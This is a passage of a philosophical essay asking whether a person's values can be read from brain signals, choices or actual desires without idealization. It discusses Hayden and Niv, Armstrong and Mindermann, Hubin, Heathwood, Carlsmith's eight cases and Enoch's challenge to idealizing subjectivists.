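Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, accept that brain activity correlates with value but deny that this shows a value signal. Such a signal would assign each option a number on a common scale, regardless of the other options available. They allow that brains can compute such numbers when needed, but doubt that people usually choose that way. For example, someone looking for a flat may choose the cheapest if the difference in rent is big enough, and compare neighbourhoods only if it isn't, without giving any flat an overall score.

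Part of Hayden and Niv's case concerns recordings that supporters of the common currency cite. In an early experiment on monkeys, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better, and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. These responses seem to track how the reward compares with the alternative. Later experiments found steadier responses, but Hayden and Niv say most of the findings still depend on the alternatives. They propose a stricter test. If neurons encode value on a common scale, two offers of 0.05 ml of juice together should produce the same response as a single offer of 0.10 ml. As far as they knew in 2021, nobody had tried this test.

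They also describe how a brain could learn to choose well without storing the values of its options. In an actor-critic system, the critic predicts how much reward a situation will bring, and the actor holds tendencies to act. Suppose four levers give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An animal that pulls them at random gets 2.25 drops on average, so the critic learns to predict that amount. The first two levers give 1.25 and 0.25 drops less than predicted, so the actor becomes less inclined to pull them. The last two give 0.75 drops more, so it becomes more inclined to pull those. As the animal pulls them more often, the prediction rises towards 3 and the differences shrink. Chance breaks the tie between the last two levers, and the actor may end up with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. An observer who read these tendencies would learn that the animal pulls the third lever, but not that the fourth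 is just as good or that the second is better than the first.

There is some evidence that people learn like this. In one experiment that Hayden and Niv discuss, volunteers learned which of two options won more often, and separately which of two others lost less often. The experimenters then asked them to choose between the worse option from the winning pair and the better option from the losing pair. They tended to pick the one that sometimes lost, apparently because it had been the right choice in its old context. This is good evidence against a stored value guiding each choice, but not against the volunteers having values. Hayden and Niv call the pattern suboptimal, which it is only if the volunteers preferred winning to losing all along.

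*The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada 2026) is the most recent defence of the common currency. On the levers, Sripada replies that the system does use a common scale, but while learning. For juice to change an animal's tendencies on one occasion and safety to change them on another, each must have an effect of some definite size, and that requires a shared unit. Hayden and Niv partly concede this. They say that such learning models presuppose a common scale of reward, but not that the scale has to be consistent in the way economists require.

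Sripada concedes more about shortcuts like the flat-hunter's, agreeing that she doesn't choose among the flats directly by their value. But she had to choose that shortcut over others, and he cites experiments in which people seem to learn how accurate each strategy is and how much effort it takes. He thinks the common currency view applies to much of human choice, with important exceptions, and describes the evidence as contested and not decisive.

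### Whether the signal is a standard

Suppose the neuroscientists who believe in a common currency are right, and an instrument can display the number that a person's brain assigns to each option. That number still wouldn't show what is valuable relative to that person, because it depends on what the person believes as well as what they want. Clippy's number for machine A, for example, was higher than its number for machine B, although A was broken. Such a number can cause a choice without being the standard for judging it.

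The closer counterpart of the slot is whatever the brain treats as rewarding in itself. In the learning models Sripada relies on, an agent has a built-in reward function, which lists intrinsic aims, such as nourishment and safety, and gives each a weight. If humans have something like this function, and Schroeder is right about desire, an observer could read at least our intrinsic desires from it.

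Even then, more than one kind of value could serve as the standard. *Economic and social values in the brain*, a review of studies of people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, distinguishes the value people experience when they get a reward, the value they anticipate, and the value that guides their decisions. A hiker might look forward to a climb, choose it over a day at the beach, and hate every minute. A scan could measure all three values, but we would still need a theory of value to determine which of them settles what the climb is worth relative to her.

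Hayden and Niv raise a further problem, which they call "the neuroeconomic relativity problem". An engineer can read Clippy's slot before she has seen Clippy do anything, whereas neuroscientists first estimate what someone values from her choices and then look for brain activity that matches. To show that some neurons encode value rather than mere preference, they would need cases where the two diverge, but they have no independent measure of value with which to identify those cases. For example, experimenters can train people to prefer an option just by drawing their attention to it, and activity in the orbitofrontal cortex changes along with the preference. The training may have made the option more valuable relative to them, or it may merely have biased their choices, and the scan would look the same in either case.

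### Two bets

The best-known evidence that people's preferences are not sitting in their heads ready for use comes from gambling. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic gave students pairs of bets like this one:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | gain of $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | gain of $3.94 |

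The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for. Of the 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among gamblers playing for their own money in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the result but confirmed it in 1979.

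If a student had a single stored value for each bet and used it to answer both questions, the answers would agree. A common explanation for why they don't is that people naming a price start from the size of the prize and adjust too little for the odds, while people choosing between bets pay more attention to the odds. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it.

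Constructing a value can mean calculating it from parts that are already fixed, as a supermarket till adds up prices. A person might work out how much she wants a slice of cake in a similar way, and *Under construction* describes research into how the frontal lobes could combine a cake's various attractions into an overall value. If construction involved only this, an observer could in principle read the value of each part and predict the total. But the reversals suggest that the weights people give to the parts also shift with the question.

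Still, the experiment shows this only for a narrow kind of case. The average payoffs of the two bets differ by one cent, and one bet offers a better chance of winning while the other offers a bigger prize. A student whose ranking of the bets depends on the question can still consistently prefer either bet to a certain loss of $2, or prefer $16 to $4. Her lack of a stable ranking of these two bets doesn't show that she has no preferences about money.

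### The inner rational agent

Many economists treat such inconsistencies as noise around a person's true preferences. In a 2016 paper on what they call preference purification, the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticize this approach for picturing a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. On this picture, the inner agent has perfectly consistent preferences, which an economist can recover by correcting for errors caused by the shell, such as distraction and miscalculation.

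A cafeteria customer takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. An economist may say that position can't matter to what the customer really wants, so one of these choices must be a mistake. Infante and colleagues ask what the mistake is. The customer may know exactly what is in the cake and how it will affect his weight, reason faultlessly, and still want whatever catches his eye. Nothing in psychology guarantees that removing all his errors would leave a preference that doesn't depend on position.

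The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who has long held that people's preferences matter to welfare economics as evidence of what is good for them, replied to Infante and colleagues. On his view, the economist doesn't need an inner agent and only has to ask which of the customer's choices is the better evidence. Infante and colleagues answered that Hausman still relies on an inner agent without admitting it. Even if he is right, his view is of little help to subjectivists, because they deny that there is an independent fact about the customer's good that his preferences could be evidence of.

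Sripada's article suggests a different reply, although he is defending a theory of choice, not a method for correcting choices. In his example, a hiring panel splits about evenly between Ana, who has the better personality, and Ben, who has the better work ethic. Then Sam, who is much like Ana, applies. About half the members still choose Ben, and the other half split between Ana and Sam. No consistent ranking of the three explains this, but a simple mechanism does. Each member's attention moves between personality and work ethic, and evidence for the candidates builds up until one is far enough ahead. Only Ben gains when attention is on work ethic, while Ana and Sam both gain when it is on personality, and small random differences decide between them.

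So a real process of valuation can lie behind inconsistent choices, and an economist who understood it could remove some of the inconsistency without imagining an inner agent. For example, she could average out the random differences. But she would also have to decide how much attention personality deserves compared with work ethic. She can use the members' view about that if they have a settled one. If not, she won't find one in the mechanism, and Infante and colleagues are right that correcting errors doesn't reveal a consistent preference.

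### What behaviour leaves open

An observer without a brain scanner can only go by a person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that no amount of behaviour is enough to reveal what the person wants.

They divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, which is a rule for what to do in every situation. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the agent's policy π when p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that, together with that reward function, is compatible with the policy. The proof takes one line, since a planner can ignore its input and always produce π.

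Suppose Ines takes tea over coffee every morning. Here are three descriptions of her:

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | What Ines takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Anti-rational: takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Tea |
| Indifferent: takes tea whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Tea |

On the first description she likes tea, on the second she dislikes it and is perfectly perverse, and on the third she doesn't care. The second gives the same policy as the first because its two reversals cancel. If the anti-rational planner −p responds to any reward function as p would respond to the negative of that function, then (−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R).

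Watching Ines for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows her whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise. What she would do with full information and plenty of time to reflect is just more behaviour, and all three descriptions fit it too. An idealizer who reads her values off her idealized choices must therefore assume that the idealized Ines is trying to get what she wants, which the choices can't establish. An idealizer can look to her attitudes instead, but then needs some account of how to identify them.

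Scientists often break such ties by preferring the simplest explanation, but this probably wouldn't rule out the description of Ines as perverse, however contrived it may seem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to that length, because it takes only two minus signs. The indifferent planner is among the simplest of all, since it needs little more than a statement of what Ines does. The description we would find sensible is likely to be longer, because it has to include her actual biases and their sizes. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

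People still judge each other's wants all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share what they call normative assumptions, about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that we didn't get these from observation alone. Lewis's rules for interpreting Karl are assumptions of the same kind. An interpretationist can say that these assumptions are part of what it is to want something, which rules out the perverse Ines by definition. A philosopher who thinks desires are brain states will regard the assumptions as a usually reliable guide to what someone wants.

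The assumptions are not perfectly stable. Judgments about what is rational vary between cultures, and in one study of a puzzle about risk, some people changed their answer after hearing an argument for the other one. This makes it hard to settle the matter by asking Ines how rational she is.

The theorem leaves open whether there is a fact about what she wants, since it applies equally to Clippy with its casing welded shut, and Clippy has a goal. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which looking inside an agent shows which of two motives explains her behaviour. Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a very strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently. She calls. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may be in love with him and want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the one hand that beats hers. If Alice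 runs on a program, an observer can tell her motive from its steps. The program of an Alice who wants money calculates the odds from the cards and calls if she will probably win, whereas that of an Alice who wants to lose studies Bob's behaviour and calls if she will probably lose. Even then, the observer must be confident that a variable labelled as the chance of winning really represents that, and neurons don't have labels at all.

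### No place, several places or no fact

The claim that humans have no single slot for values could mean that no part of the brain holds a person's values, that several parts do, or that there is no fact about what her values are. The evidence supports these three claims to different degrees.

The evidence is fairly strong that no single place in the brain contains a readable list of everything a person values. The best candidate for a common currency, in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, is a running evaluation of the options at hand, and Hayden and Niv have given reasons to doubt even that. But a preference can be definite without being stored in one place. Hayden and Niv describe how a swarm of bees picks a new home. Sites differ in about twenty ways that matter, including size, shelter and safety from predators. Each scout checks only three or four of these, and does so poorly. It advertises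 the site if it seems good enough, and scouts for different sites then compete for followers. The swarm still favours roomy, sheltered holes, even though no bee knows how good any site is overall.

What a person values more plausibly depends on several systems at once. Neuroscientists have found signals related to value in many brain regions (*Representations of Value in the Brain: An Embarrassment of Riches?*). Sripada, who defends a common currency, accepts that habits, planning and automatic reactions to reward and threat can favor different actions, in forms that can't be directly compared. He thinks the brain then selects the system it is better to rely on. This determines what the person does, but it needn't involve comparing the options. If human values are spread across systems like this, they are hard to read, though an observer with enough knowledge could still read the parts. Idealization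 would be useful evidence about these values, and might constitute a standard only where the parts conflict.

The evidence that there is no fact about what a person values is good for close comparisons between unlike things, such as a likely $4 and an unlikely $16, where the ranking depends on how someone asks. It is weak for most of what people care about. A man running for a train to be with his sister in hospital wants to be with her whether we ask him to choose, to name a price or to explain himself, and on any reasonable interpretation of what he does. Although he has no slot where his values are stored, an observer can know this without working out what he would want if he were better informed.

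## Using a person's actual intrinsic desires without idealizing

The closest thing a person has to Clippy's slot is a list of what she wants for its own sake. An actual-desire subjectivist would write down these intrinsic desires and roughly how strong each one is, then use facts about the world only to work out how she could satisfy them. The list may be hard to draw up, but once we have it, the theory doesn't require us to ask what she would want if she were better informed.

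### Finding the means

Williams describes a man who mistakes a glass of petrol for gin. Suppose his intrinsic desires include tasting gin and staying alive. Drinking from the glass won't give him the taste and may kill him, so he has good reason not to drink. An idealizer reaches the same verdict by imagining that the man learns what is in the glass and stops wanting to drink it. But that change of mind follows from the desire for gin he already has.

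The philosopher Donald Hubin, in *Desires, Whims and Values*, describes a similar mistake. Gil wants the attention of Gwendolyn, who likes muscular men, so he wants to buy a body-building course he has seen in a comic book. The course doesn't work. Hubin points out that Gil himself would want advice on how to get the muscles, not on how to do what he thinks will get them. His desire for Gwendolyn's attention gives him no reason to buy the course.

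In *What's Special About Humeanism*, Hubin (1999) splits his view, which he calls neo-Humeanism, into two claims: that anyone with a reason to pursue an end has a reason to take the means, and that reasons ultimately come from the agent's own desires, in a broad sense that includes caring and valuing. He also uses "means" broadly, so climbing Everest is a means to climbing the world's tallest mountain even though it is the same act, not a cause of it. So some mistakes about what we want for its own sake are mistakes about means in this broad sense. For example, a collector who wants to own a real Vermeer for no further purpose won't get what he wants by buying a forgery.

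Hubin also thinks idealization can do harm. A woman loves the taste of tripe, the stomach lining of cattle. If she vividly pictured where it comes from, she would be disgusted and never want to eat it again, though she has no principled objection to eating it. Idealization would then replace her apparent reason to order tripe with an invented reason to avoid it. An idealizer can answer that squeamishness is a distortion, which a good procedure would remove. But the woman wasn't squeamish before she was idealized, so removing the squeamishness would only restore her original desire.

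But the list can't simply record what people say they want. Hubin imagines a man who desperately wants the respect of his estranged brother. A psychosurgeon offers to forcibly operate on the brother's brain until he feels it. The man may well reply that he doesn't want respect *that* way. According to Hubin, he never wanted his brother's respect however it came about, only in more usual ways, such as by earning it. The surgeon's offer helps him see what he wanted, so a hypothetical question can reveal an actual desire. It is less clear what his answer would reveal if the offer concerned something his desire didn't settle, such as respect won by harmless flattery. That would be more like the case of Clippy and the rusting paperclips.

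### Which actual desires count

Philosophers who reject idealization disagree about which desires count, partly because Hubin is explaining reasons for action while most of the others are explaining well-being.

Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, defends perhaps the plainest version, on which a person is well off to the extent that the states of affairs she actually desires come about. The rival "Knowledge-Modified" theory defines well-being by what she would desire if she knew more. Murphy observes that defenders of desire theories had by then largely agreed that actual desires were an inadequate basis for well-being.

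Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, shows how much a simple theory can explain. In his version, each satisfied intrinsic desire is good for a person in proportion to its intensity, each frustrated one is bad in the same proportion, and the value of a life for the person living it is the sum. Suppose a thirsty hiker reaches a polluted river. Her desire to quench her thirst has an intensity of 5, but the water would make her ill and frustrate other desires with a combined intensity of 20. Her total is 5 − 20 = −15 if she drinks and −5 if she goes thirsty, so she is better off not drinking.

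This differs from Hubin's treatment of Gil, whose desire for the course doesn't count because he wants it only as a means. The hiker wants her thirst quenched for its own sake, and Heathwood holds that quenching it is good for her, but that the illness harms her more than the drink benefits her. He asks us to compare only the next few minutes of the two lives, before the illness begins, when she is plainly better off having drunk. On this account, many desires that seem defective are ordinary desires that have bad consequences when satisfied.

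Heathwood's theory also counts a desire as satisfied only if the person still has it when she gets its object. This excludes Sidgwick's Dead Sea apples without requiring a perfect forecast, because she no longer wants the apple when she gets it.

*Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood 2019) narrows the list in a different way, by separating being disposed to try to get something from finding it genuinely attractive. Suppose you and a friend both long for the last slice of pizza, and you say you are full so your friend can have it. You chose this freely, so in one sense you did what you most wanted, and a theory that infers desires from choices implies that you served your own interests. But the slice was what appealed to you, so if only attraction counts, you made a small sacrifice, as it seems you did.

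Heathwood has also come to doubt that only intrinsic desires matter. A father who longs to see top marks on his son's report card may want them only as a means to something else, and might have to think for a while to say what. Seeing them still seems good for him.

Hubin finds it hard to believe that a desire the person disowns, such as an unwilling addict's craving, gives that person any reason at all, however strong it is. Counting only a person's values would exclude such cravings, but it would also exclude desires that do seem to give reasons. Hubin imagines walking home in the rain from a formal occasion and feeling a sudden urge to take off his shoes and stomp through the puddles. Doing so is hardly one of his values, yet the urge seems to give him a reason. The same is true of his brother-in-law's plan to play golf in every county in Illinois.

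He therefore proposes that any desire can give a reason unless it conflicts with the person's values. The desire involving the puddles can therefore give a reason, but the craving can't. Hubin excludes conflicting desires instead of weighing them against values. If an addict's craving had a strength of 10 and his commitment to staying clean had a strength of 8, weighing them would favour the drug. Hubin gives the craving no weight, because it conflicts with what the addict values.

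Some destructive whims may not be desires. Someone walking along a cliff may imagine stepping off, with fascination and without horror, and Hubin suggests that she is only entertaining the idea, as we entertain propositions we don't believe. If she does desire to step off, and we count that desire, she has a reason to do it, but a very weak one compared with her reasons to stay alive. Hubin compares this reason to a tiny propeller pushing backwards on a speedboat, with an effect too small for anyone aboard to feel.

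Stéphane Lemaire defends a strict actualism about well-being, with requirements meant to keep it from becoming paternalistic. Such requirements address the worry that if an improved version of a person sets the standard for her good, other people could override everything she now cares about and claim to be serving her own values. Heathwood has a similar worry. He holds that someone who buys a gadget because of an infomercial is better off for having it if she is still pleased with it when it arrives, even though marketing created the desire.

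Someone can reject idealization without being a subjectivist. In *Philosopher Spotlight*, a survey of his own work, Lin (2021) describes a 2019 paper in which he argues that subjectivists about welfare needn't appeal to the attitudes people would have if they were fully informed or fully rational. But he rejects subjectivism itself, because he thinks nearly all existing versions have implausible implications about the well-being of newborn babies. A realist could accept his argument about idealization, since it concerns how best to be a subjectivist.

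### Carlsmith's eight cases

Carlsmith gives eight examples of people whose attitudes idealization might correct.

| Person | Actual attitude | What would change it | Instrumental mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfred | Wants his puppy, Doggo, to be happy | Learning that Doggo is a robot without consciousness | Yes |
| Betty | Feels passionately about a cause | Learning that her passion comes from wanting to impress a friend and fit in | Possibly |
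| Cindy | Tries to raise people's average well-being | Learning what this implies, after which she would try to raise the total | Possibly |
| Denny | Is inclined to spend $10,000 on a piano, not on preventing malaria | Vividly imagining the lives he could save | No |
| Ernesto | Doesn't want to cut off his hand, though a boulder has trapped him and he will otherwise die | Reflecting dispassionately | No, since he knows the means |
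| Francene | Ranks three cities in a circle | Reflecting on the money this loses her | No |
| Giovanni | Holds three moral views that can't all be true | Having to give one up | No |
| Harriet | Wants her co-worker to suffer, and wishes she didn't | Losing desires that she doesn't want | No |

Carlsmith thinks that only Alfred's case is straightforwardly instrumental. Alfred wrongly believes that a trip to the park makes a conscious animal happy. Carlsmith suspects that idealizing subjectivism gets some of its appeal from cases like Alfred's, although its main use is in the other cases. Hubin and Heathwood could shorten his list of hard cases, because a person's actual desires can determine what is valuable relative to her even when she hasn't made an instrumental mistake.

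Betty's case depends on whether she cares about the cause for its own sake. She may, without realizing it, support the cause to impress her friend. Hubin allows that people can have false beliefs about what they want, so he can say that Betty intrinsically desires her friend's good opinion and that the cause has value relative to her only as far as it helps her win it. But perhaps the wish to impress only got her started, and she now cares about the cause itself, just as plenty of people take up the cello to please a parent and end up loving it. In that case, the cause belongs among the things she intrinsically desires. Even if Betty would give it up on learning how her passion began, the actual-desire theorist will deny that this shows an error in what she wants now.

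Cindy's case also has two readings. Suppose a thousand people have a well-being of 10 each, and another thousand join them with a well-being of 8. The total rises from 10,000 to 18,000, but the average falls from 10 to 9, so Cindy has to count the addition of a thousand good lives as a change for the worse. If her underlying concern is that people's lives go well, and she adopted the average to express it, she chose a poor formula, and her actual concern is enough to show this. But if she wants a high average for its own sake, accepting the argument would change her goal rather than correct a mistake.

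Ernesto knows that he has to cut off his hand to survive. If he wants to live much more than he wants to keep his hand and avoid the pain, his actual desires favour cutting. Heathwood makes a similar point about someone who refuses to go to the dentist. Staying away satisfies the desire to avoid the drill, but toothache will frustrate many more desires later. In both cases, the person's actual desires determine what is best for them, without idealization.

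Many people won't like what the theories imply about Denny. He already knows that his money would save lives. If he wants the piano more than he wants to save them, and vivid imagination would only reverse the strengths of those desires, then his present desires favour buying the piano. Vivid awareness is also what puts the woman off her tripe, so anyone who says that Denny doesn't fully grasp what is at stake, but doesn't say the same of her, needs some further ground for telling the two apart, such as the belief that lives matter more than pianos. A realist is entitled to that belief, but a subjectivist would have to find the ground in Denny himself, for example in a lasting concern for strangers that the piano has temporarily pushed out of his mind.

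Hubin's and Heathwood's views have different implications for Harriet. Hubin can say that if she values kindness, her sadistic desire conflicts with her values and gives her no reason to act. This answers Carlsmith's question of why her wish should win, as long as the wish reflects something she values, since Hubin denies that values are simply desires about one's own desires. Heathwood's simple theory implies that it is good in itself for Harriet when her co-worker suffers. He accepts this kind of implication even for a terrorist who delights in the suffering of children. In his view, part of what outrages us is that such a man is doing well, and a theory that denied he was doing well couldn't explain the injustice. This argument is persuasive about well-being but much less so about reasons. Heathwood thinks that a person always has some reason to pursue his own welfare, so he accepts that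 the terrorist has a reason to do what he does.

The cases of Francene and Giovanni remain unresolved. Giovanni thinks that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is permissible to buy such a suit when the money could save a distant child, and that the two cases do not differ morally. He would give up the last view if he had to give up one. Neither he nor Francene lacks information about means, and a complete list of their attitudes would show the conflict without resolving it.

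### The fruit nobody has offered her

In Sobel's example, a person has never tried pineapple but would love it. Pineapple isn't among her actual intrinsic desires, yet it seems to be good for her.

One reply is that she wants to taste nice things, and pineapple would be a means. This is probably true of most people, but the theory would then depend on everyone having a suitably general desire. Hubin objects to a similar move in the puddle case, where a theorist tries to justify the splashing by a deeper commitment to joie de vivre. The urge to splash seems enough on its own, and so does the delight of tasting pineapple.

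Heathwood's theory has a better answer. If she eats the pineapple and loves it, then while she is eating it she wants to be having that taste, and she is having it, so her desire is satisfied. The life in which she tries the fruit therefore contains something good that the other life lacks, and the only desire that counts is one she has at the time. The theory does compare a life she leads with one she may never lead, but so does any theory of what would benefit someone. If she never tries pineapple, she misses a benefit, and the theory explains why without appealing to a better-informed self's desire for pineapple.

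This answer is harder to give about reasons than about well-being. If only her present desires count, she may have no reason to take the first bite. Lin has explored a view on which present *or future* desires can give people reasons for what they do now. But she will have the future desire only if she tries the fruit, so the view needs an account of which possible future desires matter. Lin proposes one, and notes that an important class of idealizing theories faces an analogous problem.

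### Desires shaped by oppression

Suppose Rosa's family never let her go to school. As a girl she badly wanted to go, and the refusals hurt, so over the years she stopped wanting it. She now says she is content, and she means it. Philosophers call a preference like hers adaptive, because it has adjusted to fit the available options. An actual-desire theory seems to imply that her schooling would have no value relative to her.

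Often the theory won't imply this. Rosa may want money of her own, or to understand the letters her landlord sends, and schooling would be a means to both. She might also acquire new desires at school that she would satisfy more often and more intensely than the ones she has. Heathwood makes this point about a man who is happy with Muzak and mashed potatoes. He may soon get bored with them, and they never excite him very much, so he could be worse off than a twin who loves Mozart and fine cooking. The theory can imply this without treating any of his desires as defective. And whatever we conclude about how well off Rosa is, we can still condemn her family for treating her unjustly.

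Even so, there could be a Rosa whose other desires don't require schooling and whose life would be no richer by her own lights if she had it. The actual-desire theorist then has to accept that schooling would not be good for her, which most people find repugnant. Idealization may not help, though. Rosa could know everything about schools and picture them vividly, and still not want to go. To bring the old desire back, the idealizer would have to ask what she would want if her family had treated her fairly. That changes her upbringing as well as her information, and somebody has to decide which upbringing counts as fair. This case is also the most uncomfortable one for the anti-paternalist argument for actual desires. It may be disrespectful to tell Rosa that her good depends on what a different Rosa would want, but it hardly seems respectful to defer to a contentment that her family produced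 for its own convenience.

### Compulsions

Warren Quinn imagined a man in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees switched off. He doesn't turn them on to hear anything. Quinn couldn't see how this state gives the man any reason to turn on radios.

Heathwood's distinction handles the case well. The man is disposed to turn on radios, but doing so doesn't appeal to him, so it doesn't benefit him. Hubin's test handles the case less well if we apply it directly, because the man may have no values that conflict with turning on radios. The disposition would then pass the test as easily as the urge to splash in puddles. Hubin would do better to deny that a bare disposition is a desire at all, as he does with some whims, but he would then need something like Heathwood's notion of attraction to explain what the disposition lacks.

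Derek Parfit gives a more difficult example, in which he offers to inject you with an addictive drug so that you wake each morning with a very strong desire for another dose. Neither the desire nor the drug feels pleasant or unpleasant, and you will always have a supply. If satisfying strong desires is what makes life go well, the injection would benefit you. Heathwood thinks such an addict probably has only the disposition, and so gains nothing. He also accepts that if the drug genuinely appealed to you and had no bad effects, you would be better off. He compares this to somebody introducing you to a new food or hobby, and argues that the word "addiction" prejudices us, because the usual harms are absent. This seems right, but it also shows that on his theory it doesn't matter how an attraction comes about, which is what troubles us about Rosa.

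### Ends that would vanish

The hardest cases for an actual-desire theory involve things people want for their own sake but would stop wanting if they knew more. Suppose Tomas treasures a medal that he believes his grandfather won for bravery, but his grandfather actually bought it at a market. Tomas doesn't want the medal as a means to anything else.

An idealizer will say that the medal isn't valuable relative to Tomas, because he would lose interest in it if he knew his grandfather hadn't won it. An actual-desire theorist can agree without appealing to this imagined loss of interest. Tomas wants to keep a medal that his grandfather won, and keeping this one doesn't satisfy that desire. He is making the same mistake as the collector.

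But suppose that his grandfather did win the medal, and that Tomas would stop caring about it if he read a long history of the war, because the subject would come to bore him. Reading the history would change what he wants, but it wouldn't show that he was wrong about the medal or that he had failed to get what he wanted. On an actual-desire theory, the medal remains valuable relative to him until he loses interest, and that seems the better verdict.

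These two cases suggest a test. When a new fact shows that something isn't what the person wanted, her actual desire already accounts for the mistake. When the fact would merely cause her to want something else, the actual-desire theorist can ask why it should count against her present desire. The test is clear enough in extreme cases, but many real changes of heart fall in between. A man who loves his country and learns of its crimes may discover that it isn't the country he loved, or he may come to love it less. He may be unable to say which has happened, and there may be no fact about how much of his belief in the country's decency was part of the desire.

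### Why these desires?

Enoch has remarked that his demand for a rationale also applies to Hubin and Robert Noggle, another critic of idealization. They give authority to only some actual desires, and a subjectivist who selects among our responses should be able to say why.

Subjectivists have a good reason to count only intrinsic desires. Someone puts a coin in a vending machine only because she wants a chocolate bar. If her desire to insert the coin gave her a reason by itself, she would have some reason to insert it even when the machine was empty. She would reject this, since she wanted to insert the coin only to get the chocolate. The restriction follows from how her own desires depend on one another, so a subjectivist doesn't need an outside standard of value to justify it. The case of the father with the report card shows only that the restriction can be hard to apply, or that well-being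 needs a slightly different rule.

The other restrictions are less secure. Heathwood can appeal to Railton's requirement that a person's good engage her, which attraction does and a bare disposition to turn on radios doesn't. But his main argument is that the restriction gives the right verdicts in problem cases, and someone who shares Enoch's suspicions may want to know why it does. Hubin suggests that people who govern their own lives must be able to give some of their desires no weight, but he admits that this only hints at an answer. He also describes values, roughly, as attitudes that tend to last, to explain a person's other desires, and to be relatively stable upon reflection. If we have to ask what would survive reflection to find out what her values are, a mild form of idealization seems to have returned. Hubin could reply that her values already have this stability, and that reflection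 wouldn't add new desires to the list. This reply works for attitudes that are in fact stable, but not for attitudes that some courses of reflection would strengthen and others would weaken.

### From Clippy to a person

The argument about Clippy extends to people whose intrinsic desires are definite and don't conflict. Relative to the man who wants to be with his sister, catching the right train is valuable as a means, and idealizing him would add nothing.

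The argument doesn't extend to all the theories in the same way. Heathwood considers a being that plays chess like IBM's computer Deep Blue, which pursues victory without enthusiasm and doesn't mind losing. He concludes that nothing could benefit it. If Clippy were like that, Heathwood would deny that paperclips are good for it, even though an observer could read its goal in the slot. This doesn't contradict Carlsmith, who is asking about reasons and stipulates that Clippy cares about paperclips. But it means that we can learn about a person's well-being from her list only if the list contains more than whatever steers her behaviour.

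Conflict between desires is a more serious limit. Suppose Anna must choose between a research post abroad and staying near her elderly father, and she values both her work and her duty to him. On Heathwood's simple theory, she is better off in whichever life has the greater sum of satisfied desires minus frustrated ones. The theory gives an answer if the intensities of her desires can be measured on one scale. But if there is no fact about which she wants more, or if the answer changes with how we put the question, as it did for the students choosing between bets, the theory has no definite intensities to add up.

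Hubin's theory has trouble even when the strengths of Anna's desires are clear. Going abroad conflicts with her duty to her father, and staying at home conflicts with her commitment to her work. On a literal reading of his theory, a desire gives no reason when it conflicts with one of the agent's values. Anna would then have no reason to do either, which can't be right. Hubin acknowledges that conflicting values pose a problem but offers no solution. He does suggest that people may have a limited power to choose which of their concerns function as values. Anna might decide to be, above all, a daughter who stays, and her reasons would then follow from her actual values without idealization. But while she is still deciding, her list of desires doesn't determine which decision she should make.

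## What reason a subjectivist has to idealize

Subjectivists hold that a person's own attitudes set the standard for what she should do. Some idealize, saying that Anna should do whatever she would choose after thinking calmly with all the facts. This would settle what her list of desires leaves open, but it gives authority to attitudes she doesn't yet have, so a subjectivist needs a reason to do it. Enoch argued in *Ethics* in 2005 that most subjectivists don't have one.

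### The watch

Someone who wants to know the time can make her watch more reliable by charging the battery or having the mechanism cleaned. This makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever her watch showed, the watch would be right whether or not the battery was charged. Cleaning it might change the time, but it couldn't make the watch more accurate.

Enoch thinks subjectivists are in the position of someone who cleans that second watch. His argument runs roughly like this:

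1. The natural reason to improve the conditions for a response is that the response will then track, more reliably, a fact that doesn't depend on it.
2. On a subjectivist view, the relevant responses make things valuable, so there is no independent fact about value for them to track.
3. Subjectivists therefore can't use the natural reason.
4. The other reasons in the literature also fail, except for theorists who admit that they are revising our ordinary idea of value.
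5. Unless somebody finds a better reason, a subjectivist who isn't a revisionist idealizes ad hoc, to patch up a theory that gives no support to the patch.

Enoch grants for the sake of argument that an idealizing theory could give the right verdict in every case. He denies that this would be a good reason to think that idealized desires make things valuable, since they might only track what is valuable independently of them. His case depends on having covered all the possible reasons to idealize, and he ends by challenging idealizers to produce another.

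Step 2 needs care, because a response can depend on an attitude that exists independently of it. When Clippy's casing is welded shut, an observer can tell it the truth about machine A and see which machine it then chooses. Telling Clippy the truth makes its choice a more reliable guide to its goal, just as charging a watch's battery makes its reading a more reliable guide to the time. A subjectivist can accept this because the goal is Clippy's own, and can say the same about a person whose settled desire is hard to detect. But if Anna has no settled view about how much her work matters compared with her father, idealization has no such attitude to reveal. So subjectivists can give the natural reason for idealizing when idealization only reveals a standard, but not when they need it to constitute one.

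### Getting the cases right

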